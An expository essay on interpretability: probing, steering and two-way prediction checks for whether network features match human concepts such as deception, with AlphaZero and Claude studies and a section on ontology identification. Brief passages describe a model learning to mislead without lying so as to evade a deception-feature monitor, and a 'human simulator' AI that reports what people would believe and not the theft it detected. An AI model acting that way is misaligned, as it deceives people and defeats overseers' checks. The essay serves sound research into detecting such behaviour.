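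Relying on the feature can make misleading truths, the rare kind of deception, common. If a developer blocks every message that activates the feature, 190 of the 1,000 deceptive messages get through, and 180 of those are misleading truths. Training a model to keep the feature inactive could have a similar effect, because the model could learn to mislead people without lying.

A quick check by hand could easily miss the problem. A random sample of 50 messages contains one misleading truth on average, and more than a third of such samples contain none.

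### Four checks

Researchers often start with a probe, which can show that a network's activity contains the information needed to make a human distinction. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues used probes to recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. But a probe can also recover information that the network doesn't use. Probes also produce scores like the 98 per cent in the example, and a score that high can still hide a rare kind of error.

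Researchers can look for cases where the feature does not match its label by listing different kinds of deception, such as half-truths, flattery and staged photographs, and testing each one separately. They should also look for honest messages that activate the feature, perhaps sarcasm or fiction. They can use a computer to generate unusual inputs, as in the experiments with model metamers. One clear kind of exception is enough to show that a label is too broad or too narrow.

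Finding no exceptions is weaker evidence than finding one. If a feature classifies 100 misleading truths correctly, its real error rate on such messages could still be as high as 3 per cent, and it might fail on some other kind of message. Researchers also tend to test distinctions they already have words for, so they could miss one that has no word in any human language.

Researchers can test whether a network uses a feature by changing that feature and observing the effect. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) pushed AlphaZero's activity slightly towards the pattern for a strategic theme, such as vacating a square. AlphaZero then solved more puzzles on that theme, and patterns that had done better on labelled test positions produced larger improvements.

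The effect can depend on the task, though. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), a study of Anthropic's Claude models, reports an experiment in which researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but it still wrote in Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The researchers could read the name of the language from the model's activity in both tasks, so a probe alone would not have revealed the difference. Similarly, changing a deception feature might alter what a model reports about deception without affecting whether it deceives anyone.

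Changing a pattern inside a model can also produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" while the model was working out how many legs a web-spinning animal has, its answer went from 8 to 6. That could happen if the pattern for "spider" included some of the pattern for "8". But swapping the animals took effect at earlier layers than swapping the numbers, which suggests that the model used the animal to work out the answer.

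Finally, researchers can predict in both directions, from the machine feature to the human concept and back, as Muzellec and Kar did with networks and neurons. In the example, 810 of the 820 messages that activate the feature are deceptive, so an active feature predicts deception 99 per cent of the time. But there are 1,000 deceptive messages in total, so deception predicts an active feature 81 per cent of the time. The feature therefore covers only part of the human concept.

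Two-way prediction still depends on the sample. If every deceptive message came from a seller and no honest one did, a feature for selling and the label for deception would predict each other perfectly. The method also compares only which cases the feature and the label cover, not what the model does with those cases. So it makes sense to search for unusual cases first, then apply the other checks to each kind of case separately.

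### Wrong about deception, or right about falsehood?

The label "false statement" fits the feature in the example better. If all the honest messages are true and all the plain lies are false, this label matches the feature on 9,960 of the 10,000 messages. The 180 misleading truths that the feature missed count as correct under this label because they are true.

A longer label that also listed every odd message that activates the feature could match it perfectly, but then no activation could count as a mistake. Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem. *The Concept of Representation in ML* gives the example of a brain state that usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also occurs when they see a horse in poor light. Correlation alone can't show whether the state represents "dog" and is sometimes wrong, or represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is always right.

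The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske proposed that a state's content depends on its function, which is what evolution or learning shaped it to do. If animals evolved to use a state to respond to dogs, the state represents dogs, and its activation by a horse is an error.

Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment is a difficult case for this view. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by chance, creates an exact copy of a man. The copy behaves just as the man would, but because it has no history, this view implies that its brain states represent nothing. Nicholas Shea accepts that this is true when the copy is created, but argues that its states gain content once it interacts with its surroundings and learns from success and failure. On Shea's account, a neural network can have representations without having evolved, as long as its internal states reliably guide successful behaviour.

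These theories can disagree about the feature in the example. Suppose training shaped the feature for checking facts, and a developer later uses it to trigger an alarm about deception. A theory based on the feature's history would label it "false statement", while one based on its current use would label it "deception". If the alarm doesn't go off for a statement that is true but misleading, the feature has failed under the "deception" label, but under the "false statement" label it is working properly and the developer has misused it.

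To predict what a model will do, researchers mainly need to know how it uses the feature now, and the most direct way to check is to change the feature. None of the four checks shows how the feature developed. To learn that, researchers would need to study the training data and what training rewarded, or compare copies of the network saved at different stages of training.

### What a model can put into words

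A model's own explanation may not reveal what a feature represents, even if asking for one seems easier. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* suggests that such explanations draw on only a small part of a model's activity.

Researchers developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. For each word or piece of a word in a model's vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in activity at a given layer would affect the model's chance of producing it, either immediately or later in the text. They averaged the results over 1,000 texts to find, for each word, a pattern of activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word when it becomes relevant.

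They then recorded the model's activity when they asked it about a concept, and subtracted the average activity for 100 other concepts. They split the result into a part they could build from 16 of the word patterns and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, but it had far more influence than the remainder on what the model reported. In one test, they asked the model to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it.

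| What the researchers swapped | New item among the model's five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| The word part of the two concepts | 59% of trials |
| The remainder | 5% of trials |

When they also stopped the new concept from entering the word part at later layers, swapping the remainder had no effect.

A model can also use information it has not put into this form. The researchers asked Claude to continue passages with lines of a fixed width. Claude broke its lines in about the right places, although the lens showed no numbers. When they asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared and Claude answered correctly.

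The researchers designed the lens to find patterns that affect a model's reports, so it is unsurprising that it finds them. The more informative result is that those patterns account for little of the variation. But the lens is incomplete, because it has patterns only for single vocabulary items. It shows "prompt injection" as two separate words, for instance, and might list "spider", "legs" and "eight" without showing how they are related. The model may therefore be able to put into words some of what falls outside these patterns.

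The remaining 93 per cent or so isn't necessarily alien. The features outside the word patterns mostly deal with grammar and similar routine processing, and variation is a poor measure of importance. People can't report everything their brains do either. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that we can describe an image that comes to mind but don't notice our brains adjusting our posture. Still, a model could define deception just as a person would while most of its representation remained unexamined.

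### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's concepts

People may also lack concepts that a machine has. AlphaZero is a good place to look for them, because it plays chess better than any person and learned without human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tried to extract such concepts and teach them to four of the world's best players.

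AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred in a position and compared it with worse ones it had considered. They looked for a direction v in the network's activity that satisfied

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step, where z⁺ is the activity for the preferred continuation and z⁻ the activity for a worse one. In other words, the preferred plan had to contain at least as much of the candidate concept throughout. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also favoured directions that involved few of the network's units.

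The researchers used only positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This made it more likely that the concepts had appeared late in training. They then filtered the candidates in two ways:

- **Can another network learn it?** They used an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates.
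- **Is it new?** They tried to rebuild each direction from the network's activity on AlphaZero's games, and then from its activity on games between people. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's games gave the better match, which removed 27.1 per cent of the remaining candidates.

The test of novelty is indirect. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, so the test compares how AlphaZero represents the two sets of positions. It doesn't measure how people represent them, and a grandmaster might understand an idea that rarely comes up in human games.

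One concept involved making a small positional gain that allows an unusual sacrifice later. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, where it provoked an opposing pawn to advance, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakened the opposing king enough for AlphaZero to give up its queen several moves later for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad exchange. The sacrifice would lose without that weakness. Players already knew about provoking pawns to advance, but this combination of ideas surprised the grandmaster.

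The researchers taught each concept only through examples. The grandmasters first solved four puzzles for each concept, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
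| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved. They did better on eight of the 13 concepts, the same on three and worse on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12 for that average, but the spread of these results implies at least 0.3, so the gain is less certain than they report.

It is also unclear what the grandmasters learned. Seeing AlphaZero's solutions may have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general, as Schut and colleagues acknowledge. When they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, they compared training on the concept's positions with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Having some grandmasters study random AlphaZero solutions would have helped to distinguish learning the concept from looking for strange moves. But the scores may understate what the players learned,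 because in the final round they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another.

The study is modest evidence that people can learn some unfamiliar machine concepts from examples, even when nobody can name them. The researchers could describe the concepts only roughly, so the players had to find what the examples had in common. But the study doesn't estimate how many machine concepts people could learn, because the researchers had kept only concepts that another network could learn.

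Chess is also an unusually favourable setting for this kind of translation, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters share the same board, rules and aim, and anyone can test a plan by playing it out. But AlphaZero gives more weight than the grandmasters do to space and active pieces, and less to material. Schut and colleagues suggest that this is partly because AlphaZero learned by playing a perfectly matched opponent and has no reason to finish quickly, while people get tired and can hope for mistakes. Bosch and colleagues would expect such differences when two systems share a task but not all their constraints.

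With a concept such as deception, there is no final score to show which way of grouping cases is better. A machine and a person could both predict events well and still disagree about what counts as deceptive. Teaching people how the machine sorts cases wouldn't settle whose concept an instruction such as "don't deceive anyone" refers to.

### Finding human concepts in an unfamiliar model

An AI that follows this instruction needs something in its world model that corresponds to deceiving people. AI safety researchers call the problem of finding human concepts in an AI's world model "ontology identification". An ontology is the set of kinds of thing a system uses to model the world. An informal essay, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, calls the same problem "ontology specification" and uses "ontology identification" to mean giving an AI an ontology that people have chosen.

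The essay distinguishes two ways an AI might answer questions. A "direct translator" converts what the AI represents into human terms, while a "human simulator" predicts what a person would say. Suppose an AI guards a warehouse, and thieves replace the camera footage with an old recording. A person watching the screen would say nothing is missing. If the AI has detected the theft in some other way, a direct translator would report it, but a human simulator would still say nothing is missing. Both give the same answers whenever people can see what is happening, so a high average score on such cases doesn't show which one the AI is using.

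How hard it is to build a direct translator depends on which view of representation is right. If capable systems converge, or if the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, the AI probably already has a representation close to the human concept, and researchers mainly have to find it. That can take very little data. Schut and colleagues needed only about ten labelled positions to find good directions for individual chess pieces in AlphaZero. But two systems can agree on typical cases of deception and still differ on unusual ones, so researchers would have to check those too.

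If neural networks represent tasks differently from humans by default, a network may have no single pattern that matches a human concept such as "person" or "deception". Researchers would have to translate the concept into a combination of many unfamiliar patterns, and each new kind of situation could expose a mistake in the translation. More labelled examples would help only with the kinds of situation they covered.

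If representations match only where constraints overlap, some concepts should be much easier to find than others, and researchers could partly predict which. As a rough guide, *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* predicts that advanced AI will keep fairly human concepts of everyday things such as dogs and chairs, because there may be no better way to pick them out than by the features people use. It considers alien concepts very likely in physics and mathematics, where people have often replaced their own concepts with more useful ones. It also predicts that AI will invent concepts for particular purposes, much as people needed the concept of a pawn only after inventing chess.

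This seems a reasonable starting point, but the essay does not test it, and evidence from vision suggests that everyday concepts can be difficult too. A network and a person can both recognize ordinary cows and still disagree about a cow-shaped mug. Conversely, a language model can learn physics concepts from what physicists write. An AI's training data may therefore be a better guide than the subject matter to whether its concept matches a human one.

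Even a good translation may not last, because an AI can reorganize the categories it uses as it learns. The essay describes a hypothetical AI that developers have made safe by using its concept of a human being. If the AI later stops treating human beings as a real category, the safeguard no longer refers to anything. Researchers would need to repeat their checks after further training. As an AI improves, translations should need fewer corrections if capable systems converge on human-like concepts, and more if better prediction requires concepts that people lack.
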